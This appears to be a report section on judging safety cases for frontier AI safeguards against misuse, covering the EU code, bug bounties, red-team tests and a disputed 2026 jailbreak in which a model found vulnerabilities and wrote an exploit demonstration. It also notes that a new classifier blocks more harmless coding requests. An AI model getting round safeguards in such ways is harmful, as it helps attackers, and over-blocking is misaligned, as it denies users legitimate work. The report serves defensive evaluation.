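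The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Their tests must match the skill of realistic attackers.

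The code requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to secure the weights against, including non-state outside groups and insiders. They must include state agencies only if they expect attacks from them. Signatories can state risk estimates as numbers, ratings or words, and they do not have to give a separate failure rate for each access level.

Company frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. Anthropic has two tiers for hacking. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new techniques. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights, in Tier 1, but added extra safeguards to Fable 5 because it scored so high on hacking. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is also based on what a model can do, in this case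 help novices.

These levels describe how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, not how likely an attacker with a particular kind of access is to get past them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

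FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard. As Timm and colleagues describe it, no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreaks should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The first version covers only fixed attacks, and FAR.AI states that passing does not show a model is secure. A reviewer can therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a safety case, and a pass as evidence about weaker attackers only.

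### Claude Fable 5 and why claims expire

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak of its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's system card gives the details that a reader needs to interpret that figure:

| Test before launch | System tested | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
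| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A coding tool, with no API | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | The same | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, up to 400 turns | Fable 5 | Could go back and try again after a block | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, five days adapting an earlier attack | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Its own program around the model | One method that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
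| UK AI Security Institute, a few days | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Manual and automated methods | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; partial success on longer tasks |

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts, which participants made on a different model with similar filters. Participants could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, so the figure is useful evidence about people typing into a coding tool but weak evidence about an attacker with a script. Anthropic described these limits itself. It expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which already limits how long a safety case can rely on them against such attackers.

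On June 12, after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was cutting off all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

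The severity of the jailbreak behind the order is disputed. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had identified several vulnerabilities this way and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

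Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Willison (2026) quoted a similar view, that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests and bypassed no safeguard. On June 26, CNAS still considered the severity unresolved.

The Amazon report was consistent with the bounty result because the two concerned different failures. The bounty result concerned a universal jailbreak, while the Amazon report described a technique that, according to Anthropic, worked only for a narrow kind of task. A safety case with a separate line for each failure event would have shown no known universal jailbreak at launch and several known jailbreaks for single tasks. Officials who read the second line would have had reason to expect more single-task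 jailbreaks within days. They might still have objected, but the argument would have been about whether narrow jailbreaks were acceptable.

The order also came three days after the release, much sooner than the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow their developer. A developer that plans to respond within a month should consider what it will do if a regulator or a customer acts within a week.

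Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That supports a claim about someone who copies the technique, but not about someone who changes it until it works. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats the 99% figure and notes Anthropic's admission that the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. Because the filters changed, the June results, including those favourable to Anthropic, no longer measure the new system. FAR.AI's tests in mid-July, which found no universal jailbreak, are better evidence about the version that returned, though only against fixed attacks.

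Comparisons between model versions also require the same judges. The first version of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted a success when at least two of three judging models agreed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the study to Fable 5.1, required four of five to agree and used the same panel for all three models. A reader who compares a Fable 5 figure from the first version with a Fable 5.1 figure from the extended study could attribute a difference to the model when the change of judges caused it.

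### Numbers or qualitative tiers

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks of its safeguards against hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of the scores sets the initial level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. CNAS proposes similar criteria, plus one for whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also on long agent tasks.

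Tiers like these suit quick decisions. A team responding to an urgent jailbreak report won't have time to estimate how many criminals would persist for a year, but it can judge whether the technique is public and whether it does more than a free tool. Tiers also avoid the false precision of a figure like $17.5 million, which is the product of several guesses.

But tiers can hide large differences. One reader may take "low risk" to mean one chance in 100, while another takes it to mean one in 10,000. Adding scores can also put very different cases at the same level. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that scores 4 for the capability it adds and 0 on the other three factors starts at the same level as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might give expert-level help with a single vulnerability and be known only to a trusted researcher, while the second might give a little help with several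 tasks and be somewhat easier to find. Reviewers can raise the starting rating, but this helps only if they notice the problem.

A tier also needs a date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have rated as severe at that time, but would rate as CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

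Numbers are useful in a safety case because people can combine and check them. A company can calculate how a 2% chance of a leak changes a numerical estimate, but not how it changes a rating of "moderate". Numbers also help reviewers find out whether they disagree about the test results or about the attackers. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, but they call their own a toy model and warn against relying on its details. Cautious inputs can also distort the result. If a developer doubles each of five quantities that it multiplies together, the final estimate is 32 times too high, and managers may learn to ignore it.

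Conditional failure probabilities are clearly better stated as numbers, because they come from counts made in testing. The number of attackers, their persistence and the chance of theft should be given as ranges, with a note on who supplied them. Tiers work best as triggers for action, such as fixing a CJS-3 jailbreak within a set number of hours. If a developer's framework already uses words such as "high risk", the developer should convert them into numerical thresholds before testing starts, as Clymer and colleagues do, so that nobody can choose the threshold after seeing the result.

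### A reviewer's checklist

1. *Failure event.* Would two judges agree on whether it had happened? Ask for universal jailbreaks and single-task jailbreaks as separate claims.
2. *System.* Did the testers attack the version on sale, with its filters, system prompt and fallback model? If they used a stand-in, ask for a list of the differences.
3. *Access.* Is there a line for every access level, including planted text and stolen weights? Write "unknown" in any that are blank.
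4. *Knowledge.* What did the testers know at the start, and has anything leaked since that they did not know?
5. *Budget.* Did the testers have at least as many hours, queries and dollars as the attacker in the claim, and as much skill?
6. *Attacks.* Did the testers revise their attacks against this particular defence? If an attacker with more access has a lower measured rate, replace it with the higher one.
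7. *Counting.* Is the figure a share of attempts or of targets, and how many attempts did each target get?
8. *Uncertainty.* How many independent targets were there? If the testers found no failures, ask for the upper bound.
9. *Judges.* Did people read a sample of the answers that the automated judge passed, as well as those it flagged?
10. *Enforcement.* If the estimate takes credit for bans or rate limits, who measured how long it takes to get around them?
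11. *Guesses.* Which inputs came from expert opinion? Double and halve each one to see whether the decision changes.
12. *Exclusions.* Which attackers does the case leave out, and would any of them want to cause this failure?
13. *Independence.* Who ran the tests, and would they have lost anything by finding a failure?
14. *Expiry.* On what date does each claim lapse, which events end it sooner, and who is watching for them? Ask when the developer last practised withdrawing the system, and how long it took.
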